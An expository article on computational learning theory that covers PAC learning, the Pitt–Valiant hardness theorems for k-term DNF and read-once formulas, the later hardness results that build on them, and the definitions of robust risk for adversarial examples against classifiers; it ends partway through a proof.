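# Computational limits on learning from examples: the Pitt and Valiant theorems and adversarially robust classifiers

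## What it means to learn from examples, and to learn robustly

Computational learning theory is the branch of theoretical computer science that studies which rules a computer can infer from examples, how many examples it needs, and how long the inference takes. The usual setting is classification. An unknown rule sorts objects into two kinds, and a learner receives some objects with their correct labels. From these it must produce a program that sorts new objects nearly as well as the rule does. Fast methods provably do this for some classes of rules, but there is good evidence that no fast method exists for others, even when the examples contain all the information a learner needs.

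Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant proved some of the early hardness results in 1988. A small change to a classifier's input, chosen to cause a mistake, often does cause one. Since 2018, other researchers have argued that computational barriers may be part of the reason why classifiers that resist such changes are hard to obtain. This argument did not develop from the 1988 theorems, but it uses the same framework. How far the older results apply to the newer problem depends on two details of that framework, the form the learner's answer must take and the inputs on which it must be correct.

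### Valiant's model

In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) started by observing that people recognise tables and other familiar objects without being able to state the procedure they use. He took learning to mean acquiring a program by any means other than explicit programming, and he asked which programs a machine could acquire this way in a feasible number of steps. Here, "feasible" (or "efficient") means that the running time grows polynomially, which is no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

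In the 1984 paper, examples may be partly specified, and the learner may ask a teacher several kinds of question. Pitt and Valiant dropped both features in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* (1988) and used a simpler model. Each object is described by n features, each either present or absent. An elephant, for example, is large, is grey and has a trunk. An object is then one of the 2^n possible strings of n bits, and a rule, which Pitt and Valiant call a "concept", divides these strings into positive and negative examples. The learner knows the concept class, which is the set of rules that contains the target rule, but not which rule in the class is the target.

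All its information about the target f comes from a box with two buttons. The button POS returns a positive example, drawn at random from a distribution D+ over the positive examples. The button NEG returns a negative example from a distribution D−. Both distributions are fixed, both are unknown to the learner, and the box never mislabels anything. A class F of rules is *learnable* if there is a polynomial p and an algorithm, which may toss coins, such that for every target f in F, every pair D+ and D−, and every ε > 0, the algorithm halts within p(T(f), 1/ε) steps and outputs a rule g in F that, with probability at least 1 − ε, satisfies two conditions:

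- a random positive example from D+ has probability less than ε of being one that g rejects;
- a random negative example from D− has probability less than ε of being one that g accepts.

T(f) measures the size of the target. For a Boolean formula, it is the larger of n and the number of symbols in the shortest way of writing the formula.

In this definition, ε bounds both the error of the learner's hypothesis and the probability that the learner fails altogether. The learner may get a few inputs wrong because some odd cases may turn up too seldom for any reasonable sample to include them. It may fail altogether because an unlucky draw can produce a very unrepresentative sample. These two allowances explain the model's later name, "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. Current usage gives them separate symbols, ε for error and δ for failure. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning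 Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) sets out a version in which a single distribution D generates all the labelled examples, and with probability at least 1 − δ the learner must output a hypothesis whose chance of error on a fresh draw from D is at most ε. Using one distribution instead of separate ones for positive and negative examples makes little difference to what is efficiently learnable. A rule with error below ε on both the positives and the negatives has error below ε on any mixture of them. Conversely, a learner for the single-distribution version can draw positive and negative examples with equal probability, and if its error on that mixture is at most ε/2, its error on either kind is at most ε.

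The phrase "every pair D+ and D−" matters because it makes learning distribution-free. One algorithm must work for any distribution of examples, though it is tested on the same distribution it learned from. A positive result in this model is therefore very strong, but a negative result is weaker than it may sound, because a single difficult distribution is enough to establish it. Pitt and Valiant state explicitly that their proofs show infeasibility only for particular distributions, and that the same classes might be learnable under some natural family of distributions.

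### The form of the answer

The definition above requires the hypothesis g to belong to F, the class the target came from. This is called *proper* learning. Some applications don't need this restriction. In Pitt and Valiant's example, the target is a Boolean formula, but the user would accept a Pascal program that tells positive from negative examples. They therefore give a second definition: F is *learnable by* G if the same conditions hold for every target in F, except that the output g comes from G. "F is learnable" then means "F is learnable by F", and if G is a different or larger class, the learning is *improper*.

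The task gets harder as F grows, because there are more possible targets to tell apart, but it can only get easier as G grows, because any answer that was acceptable before still is. F may therefore not be learnable even when a larger class containing it is, because the larger class also gives the learner more ways to write down what it has found.

G cannot be completely unrestricted. Servedio points out that an efficient learner must not output a hypothesis that takes a great deal of computation to evaluate. Otherwise the learner could output the raw sample with an instruction to search all of F for a rule that fits it, leaving all the computation to the user.

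### Few examples are enough if time is free

To see how many examples a learner needs, suppose first that computing time is unlimited. The learner can then go through a finite class H of hypotheses one by one and output the first that agrees with every example in the sample. If the target is in H, there will always be one. A short calculation settles whether a hypothesis that fits the sample will also do well on new inputs. Kearns and Vazirani (1994), in the textbook chapter *Occam's Razor*, give the calculation in the following form.

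Call a hypothesis bad if its error under D is greater than ε. A random example exposes a given bad hypothesis with probability greater than ε, so the hypothesis survives one example with probability less than 1 − ε and survives m independent examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^m. There are at most |H| bad hypotheses. The probability that at least one of them survives is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities, hence at most |H|(1 − ε)^m, and since 1 − ε ≤ e^(−ε) this is at most |H|e^(−εm). To push this quantity down to δ it is enough to take

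m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

With that many examples, the chance that any bad hypothesis still fits the data is at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis that fits the data is good. The argument requires only that the examples be drawn independently from D, so the bound holds for every distribution D.

A conjunction is an AND of literals, where a literal is a variable or its negation, as in "large and grey and not striped". With 20 variables, each of which can occur plainly, occur negated or be absent, there are 3^20 conjunctions, or about 3.5 billion, not counting the rule that rejects everything. With ε = δ = 0.05, the two logarithms are about 21.97 and 3.00. Their sum divided by 0.05 is 499.4, so 500 examples are enough, although there are over a million different inputs. A particular conjunction with an error above 5 per cent has less than one chance in 100 billion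 of agreeing with all 500 examples, so it is unlikely that any such conjunction among the 3.5 billion will do so.

The bound is low here because the class is small. If H were the set of all Boolean functions of 20 variables, ln|H| would be about 727,000 and the bound would be about 14.5 million examples, nearly fourteen times the number of possible inputs. But the bound can be useful even for complex classes, because the number of examples grows only with the logarithm of |H|, which is roughly the length of the description needed to pick out one rule from the class. Servedio observes that a polynomial number of examples is therefore enough even for the class of all Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which covers more or less anything a computer can evaluate quickly on inputs of fixed length.

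The hard part is searching for a hypothesis consistent with the examples. For conjunctions over 100 variables, the bound gives only about 2,260 examples at the same ε and δ, but there are about 5 × 10^47 candidate hypotheses. Whether a class is efficiently learnable therefore depends on whether a consistent hypothesis can be found without trying them all.

### The elimination algorithm

For conjunctions there is, and Valiant gave it in 1984 for a richer class. A clause is an OR of literals, and a k-CNF formula is an AND of clauses with at most k literals in each. An ordinary conjunction is the case k = 1. The algorithm uses positive examples only:

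1. Begin with the formula g that contains every possible clause of up to k literals. As g includes both x1 and its negation, it accepts nothing.
2. Draw a positive example and delete from g every clause that the example makes false.
3. Repeat this for a number of draws fixed in advance, and output what is left of g.

With four variables and k = 2, for instance, there are 8 clauses of one literal and 24 of two (leaving out those that are always true, like "x1 or not x1"). Suppose the first positive example is 1100, which makes the literals not-x1, not-x2, x3 and x4 false. The algorithm strikes out the four clauses consisting of one of these literals and the six that join two of them, leaving 22.

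The algorithm never deletes a clause of the target, because every positive example satisfies all of them. So g always contains the target's clauses, possibly with some superfluous ones, and therefore accepts no negative example. Its only possible mistake is to reject a positive example. When a new positive example is rejected, it must make at least one remaining clause false, and the algorithm deletes that clause. So as long as g's error on the positives exceeds ε, each draw has a greater than ε chance of removing at least one clause. Since there are fewer than S = (2n)^(k+1) clauses to remove, the error must eventually fall to ε or below.

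Valiant proved that 2h(S + ln h) draws are enough, where h = 1/ε and the probability of failure is at most 1/h. For any fixed k this is polynomial in n, though the exponent grows with k. The bound is larger than necessary. For 20 variables, k = 2 and ε = 0.05, it gives about 2.6 million draws. But there are only 800 distinct clauses in that case, and so at most 2^800 formulas, for which the logarithmic bound of the previous subsection gives about 11,150 draws.

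Another proof of the same result shows why the distribution-free requirement is useful. One can treat each clause as a new variable, whose value is the truth value of the clause, and run the algorithm for plain conjunctions over these new variables. Their distribution will be peculiar, since the clauses overlap and their values depend heavily on one another. Servedio notes that this does no harm, because the conjunction learner's guarantee holds for every distribution.

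### What a proof of hardness has to assume

Showing that a class is *not* efficiently learnable relies on the theory of NP-completeness. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, such as whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a given Boolean formula true. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a fast translation that turns each instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer, so any fast method for B yields one for A. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every problem in NP reduces to it. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and a single one would imply P = NP. Because a learner may toss coins, we also need the class RP (Pitt and Valiant write R). It contains the problems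 that have a polynomial-time randomised algorithm that always answers no when the true answer is no, and answers yes with probability at least 1/2 when the true answer is yes. Twenty independent runs cut the risk of missing a yes to less than one in a million. Most computer scientists believe that neither P nor RP equals NP.

Learning is linked to NP-completeness through the problem of finding a rule that fits a sample. Kanade's lecture notes, *Computational Learning Theory*, give the general method. The reduction translates an instance of an NP-complete problem into a set S of labelled examples such that some rule in the class F fits all of S exactly when the answer to the instance is yes. The supposed learner then runs on the uniform distribution over S, with ε = 1/(2|S|) and δ = 1/2. A rule that gets even one member of S wrong has an error of at least 1/|S|, which exceeds ε, so a successful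 learner has to fit the whole sample. If the answer is yes, then with probability at least 1/2 the learner outputs a rule from F that fits all of S. If the answer is no, no such rule exists. Checking whether the output is such a rule is quick, so the learner and the check together form an RP algorithm for an NP-complete problem, which would make RP equal to NP.

Every result proved with this recipe shares two features. The recipe produces one contrived distribution for each instance, and it works only if learning is proper, meaning that the output belongs to F. A hypothesis of some other form might fit S perfectly even when the answer to the instance is no, so checking the fit would not settle the instance. Pitt and Valiant's first theorem, on formulas that are an OR of at most k ANDs (k-term DNF), is a hardness result for proper learning.

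For most classes of interest, proofs that learning is hard currently have to rest on an unproven assumption. Valiant asked in 1984 whether P = NP would make all interesting classes learnable, and the 1988 paper shows that it would for practically all the classes anyone would consider. The learner draws as many examples as the sample bound prescribes and then has to find a rule of suitable size that fits them. As long as there is a quick test of whether a given rule agrees with a given example, the existence of a fitting rule is an NP question. The learner can build the rule symbol by symbol by asking a series of such questions, and if P = NP, it can get each answer in polynomial time. So a proof that one of these classes is hard to learn, although a polynomial number of examples would suffice, would also prove that P ≠ NP. Nobody has proved that, which is why theorems in this area take the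 form "not learnable unless RP = NP".

### Adversarial examples and two robust risks

Everything so far concerns inputs drawn from D. A hypothesis with an error of 1 per cent may be wrong on an enormous number of strings if D rarely produces them. Valiant regarded this as a virtue of the model. He wrote that teacher and learner need to agree only on the great majority of natural inputs, and that their "behavior on unnatural inputs is irrelevant". He suggested that thought experiments about unnatural situations may be meaningless for the same reason. His position is hard to maintain when someone chooses inputs to cause errors.

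An *adversarial example* is an input that a classifier originally gets right, altered by a small, carefully chosen change that makes the classifier get it wrong. In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) credit the term to Szegedy and colleagues and note that Biggio and colleagues observed the phenomenon independently, while work on spam filters had dealt with similar adversaries well before. The adversary here acts when the classifier is in use. Tampering with the training data is a separate problem, known as poisoning.

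To make "slightly" precise one fixes a perturbation radius ρ. For strings of bits, ρ is the number of bits that the adversary may flip, and the ball around an input x consists of all strings that differ from x in at most ρ places. It is less obvious what should count as an error inside the ball. Let c be the target and h the hypothesis. Gourdeau and colleagues distinguish two definitions that the literature had not always kept apart:

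- The *exact-in-the-ball risk* is the probability, over a random x from D, that the ball around x contains some z with h(z) ≠ c(z).
- The *constant-in-the-ball risk* is the probability, over a random x from D, that the ball around x contains some z with h(z) ≠ c(x).

The exact version requires the hypothesis to match the target's label at the changed input, while the constant version requires it to match the target's label at the original input. When ρ = 0, both reduce to the ordinary error of the PAC model.

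Parity functions show how much exact-in-the-ball risk and constant-in-the-ball risk can differ. A parity function looks at a fixed set of positions in the input and outputs 1 if the number of ones there is odd, and 0 if it is even. If the positions are the first and the third, the input 1010 has two ones there, so its label is 0. Flipping the first bit gives 0010, which has a single one there, so the correct label becomes 1. An adversary can change the correct label of any input in this way, by flipping one relevant bit. Suppose a learner has found the target exactly, so that h = c. (This is realistic for parities, since each labelled example is a linear equation modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination solves the system in polynomial time.) The exact-in-the-ball risk of h is 0 for every ρ, because h makes no mistakes. Its constant-in-the-ball risk is 1, the maximum, for every ρ ≥ 1, because one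 flip is enough to change its output on any input.

The exact-in-the-ball risk can also be the larger of the two. Let the target be the value of the first bit, let D produce only the string 000, and let h reject everything. With ρ = 1, h labels every string in the ball around 000 as 0, which is the correct label for 000, so the constant-in-the-ball risk is 0. But the ball also contains 100, which the target accepts and h rejects, so the exact-in-the-ball risk is 1. Neither risk is therefore an upper bound for the other, and a theorem about one does not automatically hold for the other.

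Which version is right depends on the task. The constant version makes sense if positive and negative inputs lie far enough apart that no permitted change carries an input across the true boundary. Zero risk is attainable only if the balls around positive examples drawn from D never meet the balls around negative ones. This separation seems a fair assumption for photographs with very small pixel changes, but it fails as badly as possible for parities. The constant version is also much easier to measure, because it requires only the hypothesis and the correct label of the original input. Evaluating the exact version requires the target's label at points outside the sample, and nobody can write down the target for photographs.

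Gourdeau and colleagues nonetheless prefer the exact version for theoretical work, because they think an adversary's power should come from making the hypothesis and target disagree, and that a definition under which the target itself can fail is a poor foundation. Under the exact version, a learner that identifies the target exactly is also automatically robust. But a PAC learner need not identify the target exactly, and Gourdeau and colleagues prove that under the exact version almost no concept class is efficiently learnable for every distribution once the adversary can flip a single bit.

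## The first Pitt–Valiant theorem: formulas with a fixed number of terms

The rule "large and grey, or small and striped" is an OR of two ANDs. A formula of this shape is in disjunctive normal form (DNF), and each of its ANDs is a *term*. A k-term DNF formula has at most k terms, each of any length. When k = 1, the formula is a conjunction, which the elimination algorithm learns quickly. But in their first theorem, Pitt and Valiant prove that for every fixed k of 2 or more, k-term DNF is not learnable by k-term DNF unless RP = NP.

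The theorem concerns the computation needed to find a three-term formula that fits the examples, not a shortage of examples. Over 100 variables there are roughly 3^300 three-term formulas, so by the logarithmic sample bound, about 6,650 examples are enough when ε = δ = 0.05.

### A colouring problem

The proof starts from a colouring problem. An instance consists of a finite set S and a collection C of subsets of S, called constraints. The question is whether we can give each element one of k colours so that no constraint has all its elements in a single colour. Pitt and Valiant call this k-NM-Colorability, where NM stands for "not monochromatic". A constraint with only one element is always monochromatic, so we may assume that each constraint has at least two.

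If every constraint has exactly two elements, this is ordinary graph colouring. The elements are the vertices of a graph, the constraints are its edges, and the two ends of an edge must differ in colour. Graph colouring is NP-complete for three or more colours but easy for two, because the colour of one vertex forces the colours of its neighbours, which force the colours of theirs, and so on until the colouring is complete or a contradiction appears. This method fails for larger constraints, because colouring one element of a three-element constraint red does not determine the colour of either of the others. The two-colour problem with constraints of any size is called Set Splitting, and it is NP-complete. The colouring problem is therefore NP-complete for every k ≥ 2.

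Only the two-term case of the theorem needs the larger constraints. Graph colouring alone is enough to prove the theorem for k ≥ 3. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states the theorem only for those cases.

### From colourings to formulas and back

Given an instance with n elements, Pitt and Valiant set up a learning problem with n variables x1, …, xn, one for each element. The examples are as follows:

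- element i gives a positive example, the string with 0 in position i and 1 everywhere else;
- each constraint gives a negative example, the string with 0 in the positions of its elements and 1 everywhere else.

They then prove that some k-term DNF formula fits all these examples exactly when the instance has a k-colouring.

Suppose first that there is a colouring. For each colour c, let the term T_c be the AND of all variables whose elements do *not* have colour c, and let the formula be the OR of these k terms. Take the positive example for an element i of colour c. Its only 0 is in position i, and T_c does not contain x_i, so T_c is true and the formula accepts. Now take the negative example for some constraint, and any colour c. The elements of the constraint do not all have colour c, so T_c contains the variable of at least one of them. That variable is 0 in this example, so T_c is false.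 This holds for every c, so the formula rejects.

A small instance has the elements 1 to 4 and the constraints {1,2}, {2,3} and {3,4}. Giving 1 and 3 the first colour and 2 and 4 the second satisfies all three constraints. The first term contains the variables of the elements that lack the first colour, so it is x2x4 (writing an AND as a product), and the second is x1x3. The formula x2x4 OR x1x3 does fit the seven examples:

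| Example | Comes from | Label | x2x4 | x1x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0111 | element 1 | positive | true | false |
| 1011 | element 2 | positive | false | true |
| 1101 | element 3 | positive | true | false |
| 1110 | element 4 | positive | false | true |
| 0011 | constraint {1,2} | negative | false | false |
| 1001 | constraint {2,3} | negative | false | false |
| 1100 | constraint {3,4} | negative | false | false |

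For the other direction, suppose that a formula T1 OR … OR Tk fits all the examples. The first step is to remove any negations. A term with two or more negated variables needs at least two 0s in its input, so it accepts no positive example and can be deleted. A term with exactly one negated variable, say not-x_j, can accept only one positive example, the one for element j. It can be replaced by the AND of all the variables other than x_j, which accepts only the example for j and the all-ones string, neither of which is a negative example. After these changes the formula still fits all the examples and contains no negations.

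Give each element i the smallest colour j such that x_i does not occur in T_j. Such a j always exists, because some term accepts the positive example for i, and a term containing x_i would reject it. Suppose this colouring violated a constraint, so that all the constraint's elements had the same colour j. Then none of their variables would occur in T_j. The negative example for that constraint has 0s only in those positions, so T_j would accept it, but the formula must reject it. Hence the colouring violates no constraint. In the instance above, x1 and x3 are missing from the first term and x2 and x4 from the second, which gives back the colouring {1,3}, {2,4}.

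A triangle with elements 1, 2 and 3 and a constraint on each pair cannot be coloured with two colours, since two of the elements must share one, and no two-term formula fits the corresponding examples. The positive examples are 011, 101 and 110, and the negative ones are 001, 010 and 100. In a two-term formula, one term would have to accept at least two of the positives, say 011 and 101. That term cannot contain x1, which is 0 in the first string, or x2, which is 0 in the second. It cannot contain a negated variable either, because no position is 0 in both. At most x3 is left, so the term also accepts 001, the negative example for the constraint {1,2}. The other two pairs of positives fail in the same way. With three colours a colouring exists, and the three-term formula x2x3 OR x1x3 OR x1x2 fits all six examples.

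### From a learner to a colouring algorithm

The rest follows the general recipe for turning a proper learner into an RP algorithm. Given an instance (S, C), the algorithm writes down the |S| positive and |C| negative examples and simulates the box with two buttons. When the learner presses POS, it gets one of the positive examples, chosen uniformly at random, and when it presses NEG, it gets one of the negative examples, chosen the same way. The algorithm doesn't need to know a target formula, because the construction determines the labels.

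The error parameter ε must be smaller than both 1/|S| and 1/|C|, so that misclassifying even one positive or negative example exceeds the allowed error. For the four-element instance, these fractions are 1/4 and 1/3, so ε = 0.2 is small enough.

If the instance has a colouring, then a k-term formula fits all the examples and can serve as the target. The learner must therefore, with probability at least 1 − ε, output a k-term formula that classifies every example correctly, and this formula yields a colouring. Its time limit is polynomial in the size of the instance, since the formula built from a colouring has at most (k − 1)n literals and 1/ε need only be slightly larger than |S| and |C|. If the instance has no colouring, no k-term formula fits the examples, so the learner either exceeds its time limit or produces an output that fails a check against them. A polynomial-time learner for k-term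 DNF would therefore put an NP-complete problem in RP, which would imply RP = NP.

The targets in this argument contain no negations, although the learner may use them. The argument therefore shows that even *monotone* k-term DNF, the class without negations, is not learnable by k-term DNF for any k ≥ 2, so telling the learner that all the literals in the target are positive would not help. Similarly, k-clause CNF, the class of formulas that are an AND of at most k clauses of any length, is not learnable by k-clause CNF. The negation of such a formula is a k-term DNF formula, so a learner for k-clause CNF could be used to solve the original k-term problem by swapping the positive and negative labels on the examples and negating the formula it produces.

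### Allowing the learner more terms

Requiring exactly as many terms as the target may seem too strict, since a user might be content with ten terms even if a two-term rule generated the data. In their survey *Recent Results on Boolean Concept Learning*, Kearns, Li, Pitt and Valiant ask for the smallest number s(k) such that k-term DNF is learnable by s(k)-term DNF. They point out that if s(k) were polynomial in k, the class of all DNF formulas would be learnable.

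The reduction gives a partial answer as it stands, because the step from a formula to a colouring works for any number of terms. A formula with ℓ terms that fits the examples yields a colouring with ℓ colours. So a learner that answers k-term targets with ℓ-term formulas would also colour every k-colourable instance with ℓ colours, and any proof that such approximate colouring is hard excludes ℓ-term answers as well. Pitt and Valiant had a result to hand for k ≥ 6: unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can separate the k-colourable graphs from those that need at least 2k − 4 colours. That excludes answers with 2k − 5 terms. By applying the same technique to the two-colour problem with larger constraints they improved this, and showed that for k ≥ 4, k-term DNF is not learnable by (2k − 3)-term DNF. With a four-term target, five terms are not enough, and with a ten-term target, seventeen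 are not. (The survey gives the weaker 2k − 5.)

There was a wide gap between this and what colouring algorithms could do. For 3-colourable graphs with n vertices, the best algorithm Pitt and Valiant knew of guaranteed only a colouring with at most about 3√n colours. They observed that if nothing better were possible, 3-term DNF would not be learnable with fewer than 3√n terms.

Better theorems about colouring later closed much of the gap without any change to the reduction. In *The Complexity of Properly Learning Simple Concept Classes*, Alekhnovich, Braverman and colleagues (2007) combined the reduction with a 2002 theorem by Dinur and colleagues, who proved that finding a colouring with k colours is NP-hard for any constant k, even when every constraint has three elements and two colours suffice. Hence, unless RP = NP, 2-term DNF is not learnable by k-term DNF for any constant k, however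 large.

The 1988 examples are limited when the target has many terms, because only n of them are positive. A formula with one term for each positive example always fits, so the examples can never exclude answers with n terms or more. Alekhnovich and colleagues avoid this limit by replacing single vertices with r-tuples of vertices. Their strings have r blocks of n bits, so there are only rn variables, but there are n^r tuples to cover, and the size of formula needed to cover them grows roughly as the r-th power of the number of colours. Feige and Kilian had proved that it is NP-hard, under randomised reductions, to distinguish graphs that need at most about n^λ colours, for a small λ, from graphs that need nearly n. Raising both numbers of colours to a high enough power turns this into a difference between formulas with about n terms and formulas too long for the supposed learner to write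 down in its running time.

So no polynomial-time algorithm learns DNF by DNF, however many terms it uses, unless RP = NP. The same proof covers answers in which each term is a *halfspace*, a rule that compares a weighted sum of the bits with a threshold. Feldman extended the hardness of learning DNF by DNF to learners that may also ask for the label of any input they choose, as Khot and Saket (2008) report in *Hardness of Minimizing and Learning DNF Expressions*. Alekhnovich and colleagues also give an algorithm that learns DNF formulas of size s by DNF in time n^O(√(n log s)), which is not polynomial but can be faster than exhaustive search.

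The reductions described so far exclude only very accurate answers. For an instance with a million constraints, the formula's error must be below one in a million. A formula that gets 1 per cent of the examples wrong may be useless for colouring, but most users of a classifier would be happy with it. Khot and Saket removed this limitation for two-term targets. Unless RP = NP, for any fixed t and any constant ε > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a t-term DNF formula that agrees with a two-term target on a fraction 1/2 + ε of the distribution. No stronger statement of this kind is possible, because one of the two constant rules, "always yes" or "always no", is right at least half the time.

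Khot and Saket reduce from label cover rather than colouring. In label cover, one assigns labels to the vertices of a graph, and each edge accepts only certain pairs of labels at its ends. For any constant δ > 0, with enough labels available, it is NP-hard to distinguish instances in which some labelling satisfies every edge from those in which no labelling satisfies more than a fraction δ of the edges. The reduction turns instances of the first kind into examples that a two-term formula fits perfectly, and instances of the second kind into examples on which no t-term formula does noticeably better than a coin toss.

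Ghoshal and Saket (2019), in *Hardness of Learning DNFs using Halfspaces*, kept the two-term target and the accuracy of 1/2 + ε but widened the allowed answers to any Boolean function of a constant number of halfspaces. The 1988 examples could not prove this result because a single halfspace separates them. Every positive example has exactly one 0, and every negative example has at least two. Ghoshal and Saket therefore had to design a distribution in which the number of 0s gives almost no information about the label. In their hard instances, one of the two terms alone classifies all but a small fraction of the examples correctly. The data therefore nearly fit a single conjunction, but the learner still cannot use this to find an accurate answer built from a fixed number of halfspaces.

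A more recent result makes the target simpler but relies on a stronger assumption. A decision tree classifies an input by asking for one bit after another, and a tree of size s is equivalent to a DNF formula of size s. *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Decision Tree Learning and Testing* (2022) assumes the randomised exponential-time hypothesis, according to which even algorithms that toss coins need exponential time to decide whether a formula with three literals per clause is satisfiable. Under that assumption, no algorithm learns decision trees of size s with error 1/n, using DNF formulas as hypotheses, in time s^(λ log log s / log log log s) for some constant λ between 0 and 1. This bound is only just above polynomial because the exponent grows extremely slowly.

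For two-term targets, the theorems of Alekhnovich, Khot, Saket and their co-authors rule out answers with any fixed number of terms, but they do not cover answers whose number of terms grows with n.

### The same rules, written as clauses

All these results depend on restricting the form of the answer. In the same paper, following an observation by R. Boppana, Pitt and Valiant prove that k-term DNF *is* learnable by k-CNF for every fixed k (Theorem 3.7). A k-CNF formula can have any number of clauses, but each clause has at most k literals.

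The proof multiplies out the target, much as one multiplies out brackets in algebra. For the four-element instance,

x2x4 OR x1x3 = (x2 OR x1)(x2 OR x3)(x4 OR x1)(x4 OR x3).

Each clause on the right takes one literal from the first term and one from the second. In general, the k-CNF formula contains a clause for every way of choosing one literal from each of the k terms. If some term is true, all its literals are true, and since every clause contains one of them, every clause is true. If all the terms are false, each has a false literal, and the clause of these false literals is false. The two formulas therefore agree on every input. A term that contains both a variable and its negation is never true and can be dropped. Each remaining term has at most n literals, so there are at most n^k clauses, which is polynomial in n for fixed k.

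The learner cannot carry out this multiplication because it is not given the target, but it does not need to. It is enough that an equivalent k-CNF formula exists, because the elimination algorithm learns any target expressible as k-CNF under every distribution.

On the four-element instance, the algorithm starts with all 32 clauses of one or two literals. After seeing the four positive examples, it has removed every one-literal clause and every clause containing a negation. For example, 1011 makes "not-x1 or x2" false, and 1110 makes "not-x1 or not-x2" false. The six clauses that join two unnegated variables remain, since no positive example has two 0s. Their AND accepts exactly the strings with at most one 0 and classifies all seven examples correctly.

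The algorithm uses only the positive examples, which in this construction depend on the number of elements and not on the constraints. For any instance with more than k elements, colourable or not, it outputs a formula that accepts the strings with at most one 0, and this formula classifies all the given examples correctly. This is why Theorems 3.2 and 3.7 can both be true. The examples that make proper learning NP-hard can be classified by counting zeros. The difficulty is entirely in writing that rule with k terms, because a k-term formula that fits the examples would contain a colouring, which the k-CNF formula does not.

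Pitt and Valiant draw the same lesson more generally. They see no paradox in the two theorems, because a learner may be able to detect the regularity in the data and still be unable to express it in the prescribed form. A learner therefore benefits from having several knowledge representations available. They write, "Often a change of representation can make a difficult learning task easy." They also note that k-term DNF alone is not learnable but its union with k-CNF is, so enlarging the class makes it learnable.

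A learner can find the pattern without finding the target. In the four-element instance, the target x2x4 OR x1x3 accepts 0101, but the learned formula rejects it. This doesn't increase the learner's error, since neither distribution ever produces 0101, though it would matter if an adversary could change 0111 to 0101 by flipping one bit.

The learner that outputs a k-CNF formula avoids an intractable search, but it uses far more data and gives a far longer answer. Over 100 variables there are 1,313,600 clauses with at most three literals, not counting those that are always true. With ε = δ = 0.05, the logarithmic bound for 3-CNF is about 18 million examples, against 6,650 for three-term formulas. A sharper analysis would not remove the growth with k. Servedio notes that every learner for the whole class of k-CNF formulas needs a number of examples that grows like n to a power proportional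 to k, as long as k is not too close to n. That lower bound does not apply to k-term DNF, and another form of hypothesis might conceivably allow learning in time polynomial in both n and k. But four decades after Valiant's paper, n^O(k) is still the best running time known for constant k.

If k can grow with n, n^O(k) is no longer polynomial, so learning with k-CNF hypotheses is no longer efficient. For DNF formulas with a polynomial number of terms, the fastest distribution-free learner that Khot and Saket cite is by Klivans and Servedio. It takes time 2^O(n^(1/3) log n), and its hypothesis is not a DNF formula. *DNF Learning via Locally Mixing Random Walks* (2025) still describes progress on this problem as limited.

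For small k, a learner can also use polynomial thresholds instead of clauses. Ghoshal and Saket point out that one quadratic threshold is enough for a two-term target, though no fixed number of ordinary halfspaces is. In the four-element instance, let u = (1 − x2) + (1 − x4), which counts the 0s among the variables of the first term, and let v = (1 − x1) + (1 − x3), which counts them for the second. The product uv is 0 when at least one term is true and at least 1 otherwise, so the rule "accept if uv < 1/2" computes the target exactly. Multiplied out, uv is a weighted sum of variables and products of two variables, so linear programming can find, in polynomial time, weights that fit the data. A target with t terms needs products of up to t variables, and the running time is again n^O(t).

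The k-CNF workaround depends on correct labels. A single negative example mislabelled as positive can make the elimination algorithm delete a clause that belongs to the target. Khot and Saket prove that, in general, no other polynomial-time algorithm can fix this unless RP = NP. Suppose an adversary may corrupt a small constant fraction μ of the labels, so that some AND still agrees with a fraction 1 − μ of the distribution. Then, under the same assumption, for any fixed t and any constant ε > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find even a t-CNF formula that is right on a fraction 1/2 + ε. With correct labels, an AND is the easiest target in this section, and the learner's hypothesis can itself be an AND.

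## The other Pitt–Valiant theorems: read-once formulas, thresholds and partial rules

Limiting the number of terms is only one way to keep a rule simple. In their 1988 paper, Pitt and Valiant also considered formulas that use each variable only once, checklists such as "at least 5 of these 12 features", and partial rules that cover just some of the positive examples. They found that all three are hard to learn in the prescribed form unless RP = NP.

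### Formulas that use each variable once

A *read-once* formula combines variables with AND, OR and NOT and contains each variable at most once, as in x1(x2 OR x3x4). A read-once formula on n variables takes roughly n log n bits to write down, so a modest number of examples is enough by the logarithmic sample bound. But read-once formulas are not learnable by read-once formulas unless RP = NP (Theorem 4.1 of the 1988 paper).

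The proof reuses the two-colour problem and its examples. Each element gives a positive example with a single 0, at that element, and each constraint gives a negative example with 0s at its elements. If a colouring exists, the two-term formula built from it is also read-once, because each element has exactly one colour and its variable occurs only in the term for the other colour.

The converse is harder to prove, because a read-once formula that fits the examples may be deeply nested and may contain negations. Pitt and Valiant first ensure that every element has a *partner*, another element that forms a two-element constraint with it. Where partners are missing, they add a new element s′ and the constraint {s, s′} for each element s. Since s′ occurs in no other constraint, it can always take the colour that s does not have, so adding it does not affect whether a colouring exists.

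Because each variable has a partner, every variable must appear in the formula without a negation. We can use De Morgan's laws to push every NOT down to a single variable. Suppose that x_i is then missing or negated, and let j be the partner of i. The formula accepts the positive example for j, whose only 0 is in position j. It must still accept this string after we change x_i from 1 to 0, since it either ignores x_i or contains only its negation. But the changed string is the negative example for the constraint {i, j}, so the formula must reject it.

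What remains is a tree of ANDs and ORs over plain variables, and the proof divides according to the operation at the top.

If the top gate is an OR, the formula has the form L OR R, where L is the first branch and R is all the others. An element gets one colour if its variable occurs in L and the other if it occurs in R. If all the elements of some constraint had their variables in L, R would contain none of those variables, so every variable in R would be 1 in the negative example for that constraint. R, and therefore the whole formula, would accept that negative example. The same argument applies with L and R exchanged.

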